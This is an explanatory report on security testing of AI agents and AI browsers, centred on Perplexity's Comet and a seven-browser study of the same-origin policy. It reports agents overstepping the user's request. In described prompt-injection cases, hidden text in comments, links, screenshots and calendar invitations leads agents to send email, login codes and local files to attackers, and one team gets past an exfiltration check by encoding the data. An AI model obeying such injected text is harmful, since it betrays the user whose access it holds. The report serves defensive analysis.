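# Security flaws in AI agents and AI browsers: how testers find them, which kinds recur, and what flaw counts show

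## AI agents, security flaws and how flaws are recorded

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that the model's output causes actions such as opening a page, sending a message or running a command. An AI browser is a web browser with such an agent built in, such as Perplexity's Comet or OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas. These products read text that strangers wrote, and they act with their user's access to email, files and accounts. Security testers find ordinary software flaws in them, as well as a newer kind of flaw in which words on a web page or in an email steer the agent. Much of this work reaches the public as counts of vulnerabilities or advisories for a product. To interpret these counts, readers need to know roughly how an agent works and how people name, number and score its flaws.

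### The agent loop

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) divides an agent into six parts: the model, a planning module, memory, a layer that runs tools, an interface to other agents, and the surrounding software that connects these to the outside world. For most purposes, a single loop describes how they work together. The software passes the user's request to the model, along with the developer's standing instructions and any content the task needs. If the model's output calls for a tool, the software runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model receives next. The loop repeats until the model answers the user instead of calling another tool.

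Suppose a user is logged in to email in one tab, has a recipe blog open in another, and asks the browser's agent to summarise the recipe page. The agent fetches the page, and the model receives, in one run of text, the developer's instructions, the user's request and whatever the blogger and commenters wrote. The model produces the summary as asked, and the loop ends. The agent works with the user's access, so it could have opened the email tab at any point, and only the model's output determined that it did not.

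A language model takes in a single stream of text, and nothing in the stream reliably marks who wrote which part. Chu notes that agent software typically feeds tool results back to the model without explicitly marking how far to trust them. In principle, the developer has the most authority, followed by the operator who deploys the agent, the user, and finally the environment, meaning web pages, files and tool results. Chu calls the failure to enforce this order "principal trust inversion" and traces every tool-layer attack in the survey to it. That finding calls for a little caution because no second reader checked Chu's classification of the papers, but the diagnosis fits the recipe example reasonably well.

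Prompt injection attacks exploit this mixing. In direct prompt injection, the person typing to the agent supplies the hostile instructions, usually to get around the developer's rules. In indirect prompt injection, someone places instructions in content the agent reads, such as a web page or an email, and the agent follows them as if the user had given them. The user is then the victim and may never see the instructions. A commenter on the recipe blog could try this without owning the blog or knowing who will visit.

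In August 2025, Chaikin and Sahib described a real case of this kind in *Agentic Browser Security*. Perplexity's Comet browser passed part of a web page to its model without separating it from the user's request, so asking for a summary could lead the agent to disclose data from the user's logged-in accounts. Both work for Brave, which makes a competing browser. Perplexity acknowledged the report and put a first fix in place within two days.

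### Trust boundaries and the same-origin policy

A trust boundary is a line in a system that data or commands should cross only after a check, such as a login. An agent has several, and Chu lists the assumptions built into its parts: that notes stored in memory are reliable, that results from the tool layer are facts about the world, that messages from other agents on a team can be accepted according to rank, and that installed tools and packages are benign. Each assumption marks a place where a check belongs. A check in one place does little to protect the others, since a filter on web pages doesn't inspect the messages that agents exchange. Chu proves this, though the result follows almost immediately from the assumption that each check has access only to its own kind of data. Chu's useful observation is that most deployed checks are limited in this way.

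The same-origin policy is a browser rule that stops one website from reading another website's data. An origin is the combination of scheme (http or https), host name and port number. When a script on one page tries to read data belonging to another, the browser compares the two origins and refuses unless all three parts match, so the http and https versions of one address count as different origins. According to *Same Origin Policy*, from the web standards body W3C, the rule is meant to let people visit untrusted sites without those sites interfering with their sessions on honest ones. The rule restricts scripts, so a person who copies a line from one tab and pastes it into another does not break it.

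An agent moves data automatically, as other software does, yet it can see every page the user has open. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points to the agent's interaction history, the running record of what it has read and done. Data from one site stays in that history, and the agent may later write it into another site. Text injected into the second page then works as a kind of "script", but the browser's origin check doesn't stop it because it isn't actual script code. Wang, Chen and colleagues also found violations in tests with no attacker. For instance, a user may ask for a summary of a page that embeds another site's content, and the agent then writes the summary, including the embedded content, into a text box on the outer page.

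### From weakness to incident

People who write about security flaws use half a dozen terms that are easy to confuse. The recipe page will help distinguish them.

| Term | Meaning | In the recipe example |
|---|---|---|
| Weakness | A general type of fault that can lead to vulnerabilities in any product | Building the model's input without separating page text from the user's request |
| Vulnerability | A flaw that lets someone cross a trust boundary the system should enforce | In certain versions of one browser, text on a page can make the agent read the user's email |
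| Proof of concept | A harmless demonstration that the vulnerability works | A tester shows it on an email account of her own |
| Finding | Whatever a tester reports, whether or not anyone has confirmed it | An entry in her report to the browser's maker |
| Advisory | A published notice of a vulnerability, usually with affected versions and a fix | The maker's notice, with the number of the repaired version |
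| Real-world incident | Actual use of the vulnerability against people who never agreed to a test | A stranger reads customers' email this way |

A flaw can stop at any of these stages. Some findings are wrong, and Cybersecurity Dive (2026) described developers struggling with a deluge of vulnerability reports, some of them completely inaccurate. Most real vulnerabilities never lead to a known incident. The journalist Greig (2026), in *Google*, reported that Google's threat researchers counted 10,740 vulnerability disclosures in August 2026, but only 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of the year. January, July and August together had more than 25,000 disclosures, so well under 1% of vulnerabilities were known to be exploited. These figures cover all kinds of software and leave out attacks that nobody noticed, but they are still a good reason not to treat a proof of concept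 as a report of harm.

Flaws are harder to count when several share a root cause, the underlying design or coding fault. Suppose the recipe browser's agent can also add calendar entries and save files, and a tester succeeds with all three tools and reports three findings. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is the public catalogue that gives each vulnerability a unique number. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) counts issues as separate vulnerabilities if they are "Independently Fixable". The three findings are therefore one vulnerability if the maker can fix them all by separating page text from the user's request, but three if each tool lacks its own permission check and needs its own repair. When in doubt, the organisation issuing the number should treat them as one.

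If four other browsers have the same problem, all five share a number when they contain the same faulty code, but each gets its own when five teams made the mistake separately in their own code. The same mistake in five browsers, each with the same three tools, can therefore be catalogued as one vulnerability or as fifteen. In either case, each maker may publish its own advisory.

The rules make a similar distinction for products that follow a common specification. If the specification can be implemented securely but the products fail to do so, each known vulnerable product gets its own number. If the specification allows no secure implementation, one number covers all the products. This distinction could matter a good deal for MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools or data to agents through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol.

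Incomplete fixes also complicate numbering, because an issuer may treat the remaining flaw as a new vulnerability or keep the old number. Brave's testers found Perplexity's first fix for the summary flaw incomplete a day after it appeared, and after publication they reported that the problem partly persisted. Under the rules, an issuer could have used one number or several.

### CVE, CWE, CVSS and GitHub advisories

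More than 530 organisations may issue CVE numbers, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Many are vendors that number flaws in their own products, and the vendor usually gets to decide first whether to number a flaw. If a flaw is already public and the vendor declines to number it or doesn't respond within 72 hours, the decision passes to a body higher in the programme. A CVE record must name at least one product that is or may be affected, give the type of flaw, describe it in prose and link to a public source. It doesn't have to offer a fix or state how many people use the product or whether anyone has attacked it.

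CVE-2024-3303, listed in the public vulnerability database GCVE, is a simple example. The flaw, in the software-development platform GitLab, let an attacker use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue (an entry in a project's task tracker). The record lists the affected versions and the type of weakness. Its number contains the year 2024, but it appeared in February 2025, so anyone counting records by year has to decide which year to use.

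The catalogue leaves out flaws that nobody makes public. The rules encourage vendors to disclose any flaw that could do significant harm or that requires others to act, but a vendor that finds and quietly fixes a flaw in its own hosted service may leave no public record of it. OpenAI's numbering policy (2025) covers only externally reported security issues, meaning those discovered outside its standard internal processes. Under guidance from a CVE Program pilot, any disclosure that meets the criteria gets a number, whatever its severity. The total is therefore very large. Abdullahi (2026) reported in November that the year's disclosures had passed 100,000.

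Agents also raise the question of what counts as a vulnerability. Issuers are not allowed to accept or refuse a flaw solely because the technology is AI. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* mention a draft playbook on when a model's misbehaviour amounts to a security flaw, which covers prompt injection among other things. The working group behind it held that most such issues arise in the applications built on models rather than in the models themselves.

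CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration), published by the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, classifies types of weakness. The April 2026 version has 944 entries. MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* lists 17 of these as relevant to AI. Only four of the 17 are specific to AI technology. The other 13 are long-known weaknesses such as missing authorisation, command injection (outside input changes a command that the program runs) and path traversal (a request reaches files outside the folder meant for it). MITRE adds that many publicly reported AI vulnerabilities stem from weaknesses common to most kinds of software.

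A CWE label is accurate only if the flaw's root cause was identified correctly. MITRE's *CVE → CWE "Root Cause Mapping" Guidance* separates words for causes, such as "missing authentication", from words for results, such as "gain privileges", and states that the industry does not yet do this mapping accurately at scale. Prompt injection has its own entry, number 1427, but a note in MITRE's *CWE-1427* says that indirect prompt injection may have a different root cause, such as misplaced trust in a third-party source, and may then need a different label. A search for 1427 will therefore miss some of the cases that matter most for agents.

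The opposite error is possible too, because one record can carry several labels. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists a November 2026 record for Kiro, a coding agent from Amazon Web Services, under both prompt injection and operating-system command injection, so a chart of flaws by type would count it twice. When the agent used certain models, crafted content could cause commands to run in a subscriber's hosted workspace. Amazon fixed the flaw, customers did not need to take any action, and the record shows no exploitation.

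The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), owned by the non-profit FIRST, rates the severity of flaws from 0 to 10. In the current version, scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 to 10.0 critical. *Vulnerability Metrics*, published by the US standards agency NIST, states that "CVSS is not a measure of risk". NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which republishes CVE records with added detail. The NVD's scores reflect only a flaw's innate characteristics, not whether attackers are using it or what a particular organisation stands to lose. When a vendor gives no details, NVD staff assume the worst and assign 10.0, so the highest score may reflect a lack of information rather than a severe flaw.

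The source of the scores has changed as well. The NVD used to score every record, even if the issuer had already scored it. In April 2026, after submissions had grown by 263% between 2020 and 2025, NIST (2026) stopped routinely adding a second score. Its staff now add details promptly only to priority records. If the vendor issued a record's number, the vendor's own score may be the only one on the record.

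Maintainers of open-source projects on GitHub, the code-hosting company, can publish repository advisories about security flaws in their projects. GitHub's *Global security advisories* describes the wider database, which divides advisories into reviewed, unreviewed and malware. GitHub checks the reviewed ones for validity and ties each to a software package. It imports unreviewed ones automatically from the NVD without checking them for validity or completeness. A closed commercial browser largely falls outside the database's scope, however many flaws it has. The database holds advisories that originated on GitHub as well as CVE records, so a project's advisory count and its CVE count may differ. GitHub also issues CVE numbers. It had issued more than 7,000 in 2026 by the time of Cybersecurity Dive's report, which a GitHub employee believed to be an annual record for any issuer.

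### How testers look for flaws

In a commissioned audit, the vendor hires specialists to examine its product, often with access to code and designs that outsiders lack. In outside research, people without such a contract test what they can reach and report what they find. A comparative study puts several products through the same tests. In an automated scan, testers run a program over a large number of products to look for known patterns, and may or may not check each match by hand. In repeated attack trials, testers run attacks many times and measure the attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach their goal.

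The same model can respond differently to the same input, so one failed attack is weak evidence that a system is secure. MITRE recommends running each test case several times and testing again whenever the model changes. A single project can combine methods, as Wang and colleagues did when they ran their attack trials on five browsers and six underlying models. Vendors hire auditors, while many outside researchers sell security products or, like Brave's researchers, work for a competitor.

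## Perplexity's Comet: one browser tested by several teams

Perplexity makes Comet, a browser with an AI assistant in a side panel. The assistant can read the open page, search the user's browsing history and operate the browser much as a person would. One security firm has tested Comet under contract, and at least five other teams have tested it without one. Their reports overlap enough to compare what each kind of tester finds and to see how well the fixes held.

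### The audit before launch

Perplexity commissioned the earliest of these tests before it released Comet. The security consultancy Trail of Bits carried out the work in April 2025 and described it in *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet*, published in February 2026.

Before trying any attacks, the auditors at Trail of Bits built a threat model, which sets out what in a system is worth protecting, where it sits, and how an outsider's data could reach it. They divided Comet into two main zones. The user's own machine holds browser profiles, cookies and browsing data, while Perplexity's servers host the chat and agent sessions. The auditors then found that the assistant's tools for fetching pages, controlling the browser and searching the history all move data between the zones.

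Suppose an attacker runs the recipe blog from the earlier example. The page's text goes to an agent session on Perplexity's servers. The model's output there can call the browser-control tool, which acts on the user's machine, where cookies keep the user logged in to email. Whatever the tool reads goes back to the session, and the agent can then send it to the attacker's server by visiting another page. Each step is normal for an assistant that browses. The danger is obvious only when the whole route is mapped, and the map also let the auditors test specifically whether text on a web page could cause private data to reach an attacker.

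Trail of Bits identified four attack techniques and built five exploits (working demonstrations) from them. Each technique disguised text on a page as something with more authority than a page should have: directions for summarising, a security check, a system message, or a request from the user. In all five exploits, when the user asked for a summary of a page the attacker controlled, the agent sent the user's Gmail messages to the attacker's server.

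The CVE Program counts flaws separately if a vendor could fix them independently, and by that test Trail of Bits found one vulnerability in Comet and demonstrated it in five ways. All five exploits would fail if Comet reliably kept page text from counting as instructions. They would also fail if the agent could not take email to an unrelated site in the middle of a summary. The exploits differ mostly in the story used to persuade the agent, and their techniques overlap, since three of the five combined two techniques. Trail of Bits still writes of "vulnerabilities" in the plural, and a news story could defend a count of four, for the techniques, or five, for the exploits.

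Counting four flaws is easier to justify if nobody knows how to build a single repair for all of them. A vendor that can only train or filter against known patterns must handle fake system messages and fake security checks separately, and it may succeed with one and not the other. The list of four is useful to an engineer writing those filters, but a count of one is more useful to a reader who wants to know how much was wrong with the browser.

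One exploit used a fake warning that contained accidental spelling mistakes. When the auditors corrected the spelling, the agent dismissed the warning as fraudulent. Trail of Bits concluded that the mistakes were necessary for the exploit to work. That may be too strong, because the post does not give the number of times the auditors ran each version. Even so, a tester who happened to spell the words correctly would have recorded a failed attack and might have moved on. Similarly, a vendor who replays an old exploit after an update and sees it fail has learned little about whether the flaw is still there.

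The post quotes Kyle Polley, Perplexity's security lead, crediting the audit with helping the company "identify and close these gaps before launch". Trail of Bits does not describe a retest, so the claim that the gaps were closed comes only from Perplexity.

### Brave's report and a fix that did not hold

Three months after the audit, Brave's researchers found that Comet mixed page text with the user's request, the flaw mentioned earlier. Brave, a competitor, had examined Comet for comparison while building agentic browsing into its own assistant, Leo.

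Chaikin and Sahib demonstrated the flaw with a comment on the discussion site Reddit. When a user asked Comet to summarise the page, the agent followed instructions hidden in the comment. It collected the user's email address and a one-time login code from Gmail, then posted both where the attacker could read them. The attacker could then take over the user's Perplexity account. The attacker did not need to own a website, and the user did nothing after asking for the summary.

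This is close to what Trail of Bits had shown in April, when a user asked Comet to summarize a page and hostile text on the page made it leak private email from the user's account. Perplexity may well have blocked the five exploits it knew about, but it had not removed the root cause.

Brave reported the flaw on 25 July 2025. Perplexity deployed a fix on 27 July, but Brave retested it the next day and found it incomplete. On 11 August Brave gave notice that it would publish its findings. Its final test on 13 August suggested that the flaw was gone, and it published on 20 August. Later testing showed that Perplexity still had not fully stopped this kind of attack, and Brave reported it again.

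The same team tested the same flaw several times in about a month and changed its verdict twice. Chance is a likelier explanation than carelessness. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) points out that defences which filter suspicious input, or try to separate instructions from untrusted content, typically make an attack less likely to succeed but don't eliminate that class of attack. A retest can therefore miss a flaw that is still there. If a fix cuts an attack's success rate to one in twenty, ten attempts in a row will all fail about 60% of the time, and an honest tester will report that the flaw appears to be patched.

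Chaikin and Sahib also proposed fixes that depend less on the model's judgement. The browser would ask the user before any sensitive step, such as sending an email, and would keep agentic browsing separate from ordinary browsing, so that a user who only wants a discussion summarised does not also give the agent access to a bank account.

### Links, pictures and a game

On 27 August, a week after Brave published, the browser-security vendor LayerX reported a flaw that attackers could exploit through a link, without a hostile page. Comet accepted requests to its assistant inside web links and treated them as the user's own. Clicking a prepared link could make the agent take material from its memory of earlier tasks, or from connected services such as Gmail and Google Calendar, and send it to an outside server. Comet had a check meant to stop sensitive data from leaving, but LayerX got past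 it by encoding the data first.

Perplexity replied that it could not identify any security impact and marked the submission "Not Applicable". LayerX went public in October, according to Security Boulevard's *Report Details Security Weakness in Comet AI Browser from Perplexity* (2025). CyberInsider's *Comet AI browser vulnerable to full data exfiltration via malicious URLs* reports that LayerX made two submissions, one on 27 August about the injected instructions and one on 28 August about the data exfiltration, and that Perplexity gave both the same label.

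Counting two flaws is reasonable here because each needs its own fix. A better check on outgoing data would not stop instructions in a link from reaching the agent, and blocking those instructions would leave the weak check open to other attacks. Neither fix would have solved the flaw Brave found. The fix for that flaw, separating page text from the user's request, would not block instructions in links, because the agent treats the link as part of the user's request.

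A vendor's first rejection of a report is weak evidence that the report is wrong, and Perplexity seems to have changed its mind later about this one. *CometJacking* (Hake, 2025) quotes a company spokesperson telling TIME that "the original bug report was vague, which led to confusion", and that Perplexity had since deployed a fix and found no evidence of exploitation. Hake's article is second-hand and appeared on a marketing company's site, so it deserves some caution. Something similar happened to another team that month. *Perplexing* (2025), by the security firm ActiveFence, showed that hidden text could make Comet display phishing links. An update to it says that Perplexity reassessed the report after disclosure and raised its classification.

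In October, Brave reported a different way to attack Comet, using the feature that lets users take a screenshot of a page and ask questions about it. Chaikin and Sahib, in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, showed that text too faint for a person to notice could reach the model through the screenshot and steer the agent. Checks designed for the text of a page did not help. Comet's code is closed, and the researchers could not tell exactly how the browser extracted the words from the image.

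Brave's researchers reported this flaw on 1 October, gave notice of publication the next day and published on 21 October. Their timeline lists no reply or fix. They had found a related flaw in another AI browser, Fellou, and argued that AI browsers in general have the problem. Brave benefits when readers distrust rival browsers, but the argument also counts against its own plans for Leo, and Perplexity had accepted Brave's earlier report as valid.

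LayerX sent Perplexity another report on 20 October. It had built a web page with a puzzle game that led agents to act as if ordinary rules no longer applied. Agents in six products, including Comet, then copied login credentials from a test account. LayerX lists Perplexity's response as "Closed / ignored" and OpenAI's as "Fixed". The public heard of the flaw only eight months after the submission, in coverage such as Android Authority's *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach* (2026), published on 30 June.

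### Zenity's report and a limit written in code

Comet's best-documented repair began two days after that LayerX submission. On 22 October 2025 Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, reported that a calendar invitation could make Comet read files on the user's computer and send their contents to an outside website. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* calls the attack "zero-click", though the user had to take one step, asking Comet to accept the meeting. In one run Comet displayed a warning after it had sent the data, and in another it displayed no warning.

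Any browser can show a local file when the user types in its location. Nobody considers this a flaw, because the user chose to open the file. Comet's agent had the same ability and could use it whenever the model's output called for it. Zenity says the attack exploited no traditional software vulnerability and that Comet operated as designed. It still counts as a vulnerability under the definition used here, because an outsider's text in a calendar entry led the agent to access the user's disk without a check.

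Zenity's testers revised the invitation on their own accounts until it worked reliably across a range of ordinary requests. An attacker could do the same in private and then need only one attempt against the real target, so a low success rate for a first draft is not very reassuring.

The repair took 114 days. Bugcrowd, the platform that handled the submission, raised its severity to P1 in November. Perplexity acknowledged the vulnerability on 4 December, six weeks after the report, and issued a fix on 23 January 2026. Four days later, Zenity confirmed that the original route no longer worked but found that a different form of the same file address bypassed the fix. Perplexity began work on this the same day, and Zenity extended its publication deadline from 90 days to 120. Perplexity issued a second patch on 11 February, and Zenity confirmed on 13 February that it worked.

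Perplexity's fix had two parts. Comet's code now blocks the agent from opening local files, whatever the model outputs, though users can still open them by hand. Zenity calls this a hard boundary. The second part is a soft boundary, a stricter requirement that the agent ask the user to confirm sensitive actions. This still depends on the model to recognise that an action is sensitive.

In both Brave's case and Zenity's, the first fix failed. In Zenity's case, the January patch missed one way of writing an address. A programmer can list and block every way of writing an address, and a tester can check the list, but nobody can list every way to phrase an instruction. That is a good reason to trust the February confirmation more than Brave's August one. The block only keeps the agent away from local files, so a calendar entry could still steer it somewhere else. CyberScoop's *Researchers discover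 suite of agentic AI browser vulnerabilities* reports a second flaw found by Zenity, in which Comet could take control of a password manager if the user was signed in. That flaw needed a separate fix because blocking local files would not have prevented it.

Perplexity and SquareX, another security firm, did not agree on the facts of their dispute about Comet. SquareX demonstrated that an interface inside Comet could run commands on the user's computer. SecurityWeek reported that Perplexity could not open SquareX's bug report and received no answer when it asked for access. SquareX conceded that its demonstration needed some action by the user, but said that it aimed to show how much the interface was permitted to do, and that its researchers never saw a request for permission.

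### What auditors see and what outsiders see

Trail of Bits worked with Perplexity's engineers, so it could include the company's servers in its map of the system. Outsiders have to infer how the servers work from the browser's behavior, as Brave did with the screenshots. The auditors also found their flaw before the browser's public release, when a proof of concept put nobody's mail at risk and the design was presumably easier to change.

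The public got much less from the audit, which Trail of Bits did not describe publicly until ten months later. In the meantime, the 2025 AI Agent Index, hosted at MIT, recorded "None found" under third-party testing of Comet. That entry matched the public record, but anyone who compared products by their published audits would have marked Comet down for lacking testing it had already undergone.

A threat model also directs attention to whatever it includes. The published version lists browser profiles, cookies and browsing data on the user's machine, but not the user's other files, which Zenity reached six months later. The auditors may have considered those files and left them out of a short blog post. Still, the auditors' published exploits all end in stolen email, while the outside teams together reached login codes, calendars, local files and a password manager.

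Part of that difference comes simply from the number of testers and the time they had. Several teams with different habits tried different attacks on the version people were using, after Perplexity had changed it. Brave and Zenity could also retest Perplexity's fixes, and both found gaps that the company had missed. A contract covers a fixed period, so the April audit could not have caught a fault in a later patch, from January.

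The vendor pays the auditor and usually has a say in what becomes public. The outside testers in this case all benefit from alarming results, since Brave competes with Perplexity and the rest sell security products. These incentives are a reason to rely more on what a team showed and what the vendor then changed than on words such as "critical", but not a reason to assume a demonstration is false.

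### Perplexity's defences and the state of Comet

Perplexity describes a layered defence. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity's BrowseSafe tries to patch the gaping security holes*, Comet treats everything its web tools return as untrusted, and a small, fast classifier scans it for injected instructions. When the classifier's result is uncertain, a larger model checks the content. Perplexity uses these borderline cases for retraining. ICAI's *Perplexity Introduces Enhanced Controls and Safeguards for Comet Assistant* describes a November 2025 update that shows the agent's actions step by step and asks the user for permission before the agent logs in to a site or completes a purchase. Evoke Security (2025) quotes the company's guiding principle: "Strong security should not necessitate major degradations in user experience."

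That principle limits how strict a filter can be, because blocking too many harmless pages makes the browser tiresome to use. A filter can also let attacks through. eSecurity Planet's *Red-Teaming BrowseSafe Exposes AI Browser Guardrail Gaps* reports that the security firm Lasso achieved a 36% bypass rate within hours against the openly released version of Perplexity's classifier. That figure applies to the filter, not the whole browser.

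The company's own researchers have since published the most detailed evidence on both problems. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, drew on pages that a deployed browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. The agent's classifier had flagged about 603,000 of them. The researchers added a sample of pages that matched simple text patterns, removed duplicates, and had three large models vote twice each on whether a page really contained an instruction meant to divert an agent. Only 58,036 pages passed, so by this stricter standard most of the classifier's flags were false alarms. (The vote is itself a judgement by models, and the standard could be too strict.)

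Even so, tens of thousands of live pages carried text intended to divert an agent, so researchers are no longer the only people who write hostile instructions on ordinary websites. Perplexity had told SecurityWeek that it knew of no attacks aimed at Comet users. Both can be true, because the text may be aimed at any agent that reads the page and may have no effect.

Chen and colleagues trained two new detectors on this material. The text detector wrongly flags 1.35% to 7.40% of harmless pages, depending on the format it receives them in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the best of the general models at the same task, wrongly flags about 14% to 15%.

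However, a model's ability to detect an injection was a poor guide to whether it would resist it. The researchers gave fifteen models ordinary tasks on pages with injections. In 74% of the cases where a model followed the injected instruction, the same model had flagged that page as an attack in a separate test. Against seven target models, the original injections achieved the attacker's full goal on at most 4% of tasks. When software could revise an injection over as many as 64 attempts, success rose to between 31% and 95%, depending on the model. These sandbox tests covered models rather than Comet with all its layers, so they do not give a success rate for the browser. They do support Zenity's point about attackers who practise in private, and they come from a company that would benefit from reporting lower success rates.

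SQ Magazine reported that Perplexity launched an enterprise version of Comet in March 2026. It gives a company's administrators control over the browser and connects to security software from CrowdStrike. Cubbins (2026) reported in *Perplexity just gave paying Comet subscribers another huge reason* that since September the agent's control of the browser has required separate paid credits, which annoyed existing subscribers. Fewer people may now use this feature, which is the riskiest, although Perplexity did not present the charge as a security measure.

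The newest complaint concerns Perplexity's own handling of data. Bot Mutiny's *Perplexity Comet Browser Class Action Over Browsing URLs* (2026) describes a suit that two California users filed on 27 November. They allege that Comet sent the full address of every page they visited to Perplexity's servers, even after they had switched off the browser's access to their history. These addresses can contain search terms and other private details. The complaint doesn't involve an attacker, but the data allegedly followed a path that Trail of Bits drew in April 2025, from the user's machine to the company's servers. No court has yet heard the users' claims, and the complaint doesn't include Perplexity's side.

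## Seven AI browsers and the rule that keeps websites apart

In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) of the University of Washington tested whether the same-origin policy still keeps websites apart once an agent can read all of them. They ran the same simple tests on seven AI browsers in late January and early February 2026, whereas much of the testing of Comet examined that one browser in depth. They presented the results at a workshop in Rio de Janeiro on 26 April.

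The seven were Brave's Leo, OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, Chrome with Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Microsoft's Edge with Copilot, Firefox's AI Mode and Perplexity's Comet. Claude for Chrome is an extension that users add to Chrome, while the other six come with the browser. The researchers tested Atlas with and without its Agent Mode, in which the agent clicks and types for the user.

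### The same pages for every browser

To compare the agents on the same test, Roesner and Kohlbrenner built a few web pages about a fictional Alice and put them on two domains, so that browsers would treat them as separate sites. One page stated that Alice likes cats. It also contained a frame, a window that displays a second page. The page in the frame came from the other domain and stated that she likes horses. The researchers then asked each agent which animals Alice likes. If the answer included horses, the agent had read content from the other site. They also planted more animals in hidden text, in text below the visible part of a page, and in text that appears only for a user with a particular cookie.

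The researchers recorded a behaviour as present if an agent showed it even once. When an agent failed or refused, they repeated the request at least three times in fresh chats. Their positive results are therefore more reliable than their negative ones, because three repeats can easily miss an occasional behaviour. They couldn't always tell whether an agent lacked an ability or had it and declined to use it. This matters because an attacker with better wording may overcome a refusal but can't give the agent a tool it doesn't have.

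The study used some permissive settings. Claude for Chrome was set to act without asking, and Atlas's Agent Mode could use the user's logins. Those settings are reasonable for testing how far an agent can reach, but the study is a poor guide to how the products behave with more cautious ones.

| Product | Reads another site's frame | Reads another site's open tab | Types into a page when the user asks | Uses past chats in other tabs |
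|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
| Atlas, ordinary mode | No | Through chat memory | Asks to switch to Agent Mode | Yes |
| Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
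| Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | Yes |

### One attack, and three browsers that met the conditions

According to a University of Washington news release, four of the seven browsers "create ways for malicious actors to bypass" the same-origin policy. The researchers attacked only one of the four, Atlas in Agent Mode. In the other three, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet, they found the conditions for a similar attack but had no injected text that worked. They hadn't tried very hard to write any, because other teams had already published plenty of prompt injections.

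The attack requires an agent that can read content from another site and enter text where the attacker will receive it. The table shows which products grant these two permissions. Text on a page must also steer the agent, which is a failure of the model and its filters. Roesner and Kohlbrenner met all three conditions in Atlas. When the user asked for a summary of a page, the agent included text from another site's frame and entered the summary into a form that went to the attacker's server.

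The attack also worked in the other direction, with a frame taking content from the page around it. This version is more worrying because an attacker can get a frame into a page the user trusts by buying an advertisement, whereas sites that hold secrets generally don't expose them inside other sites' pages.

The Atlas result is also limited. The researchers describe their injection as simplified, and in their basic test of whether agents obey a page, the user asked the agent to follow the page's instructions, which few real victims would do. Atlas complied, while Claude, Comet and Gemini refused. OpenAI declined the report because it did not contain a full end-to-end prompt injection. That describes the evidence fairly, but it's a weak reason to leave the permissions as they are, since OpenAI has acknowledged that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved.

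The refusals prove even less, because Comet passed the simple test months after Brave and Zenity had each made it follow instructions in a stranger's text. A comparative study is useful for showing what each agent can reach, but it spreads its effort over too many products to give strong evidence that any of them is safe.

Claude for Chrome was the only product whose agent could insert its own script into a page, including a frame from another site. In one demonstration, the agent followed instructions in a frame and changed the text of the surrounding page, which belonged to a different site. This finding falls between a condition for an attack and a working attack. A person had to click "Yes" first, so the researchers showed a dangerous capability but not that an outsider could trigger it unaided.

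The count of four also depends on when the researchers ran their tests. Gemini could not type into pages until Google released a feature called Auto Browse in late January 2026. The researchers would have counted three if they had run the same tests a month earlier.

### Permissions, exposure and memory

According to the University of Washington's release, browsers that gave their agents fewer permissions were generally safer. Firefox was the least risky of the seven and the most limited. Its agent receives only the text of the outer page, and only after the user clicks a button to summarise it. Edge's agent read other sites' tabs freely but could not type into a page, so it could have picked up private data but could not have passed it on that way.

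This link is partly built into the method, because Roesner and Kohlbrenner inferred exposure from the permissions and did not measure how often each browser lost data. Seven products would also be too few to establish a correlation. The argument still holds, because if an agent can read a frame and type into a form, only the model's judgement keeps the two sites apart. In the researchers' words, the policy "is reduced to the strength of the agent's defenses against prompt injections".

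Some permissions go further than users may expect. Claude for Chrome and Atlas in Agent Mode could read a password the user had typed, even though the page displayed it as dots.

Data can also cross between sites through the agent's memory. Near the end of the experiments, the researchers asked Comet what Alice likes, and it listed seven animals from earlier chats and pages. Atlas and Gemini also combined information from pages on different domains, on at least some attempts. Roesner thinks the agents were probably revising and compressing their memory, which can remove the record of where a fact came from. Atlas sometimes attached facts to the wrong page. A false statement on one site could therefore turn up later in an answer about another site, a form of memory poisoning that needs no injected instruction.

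### How a nuisance becomes data theft

In January 2026 Trail of Bits, the consultancy that had audited Comet, published a more general model of the problem in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*. It had tested several AI browsers but did not name them because the vendors declined coordinated disclosure, the practice of reporting a flaw privately and publishing it after a fix or an agreed delay. Outsiders therefore can't check whether those vendors have fixed the flaws, so the post is more useful for thinking about the problem in general than as evidence about a particular product.

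The threat model has four trust zones. The chat context holds the conversation and everything the agent has read. Third-party servers run the language model. Each website the user visits is a separate zone. The external network is the rest of the internet, including pages that attackers control. Every tool moves data from one zone to another, and Trail of Bits sorts the unwanted movements into four classes.

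| Class | Unwanted flow | Example |
|---|---|---|
| INJECTION | From the internet into the chat | A stranger's comment enters the model's input |
| CTX_IN ("context in") | From a user's website into the chat | The agent reads private email |
| REV_CTX_IN ("reverse context in") | From the chat into a website or the browser's records | The agent logs the user in to an account |
| CTX_OUT ("context out") | From the chat to the internet | The agent opens a page and data goes out with the request |

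If a commenter's hidden text on the recipe blog only gets into the chat, the harm may be as minor as the agent reporting the wrong oven temperature. If the agent can also send requests to outside sites, the commenter may obtain whatever the user has typed in that chat. If the agent can read email as well, the commenter can steal private messages, as the auditors had already shown in Comet.

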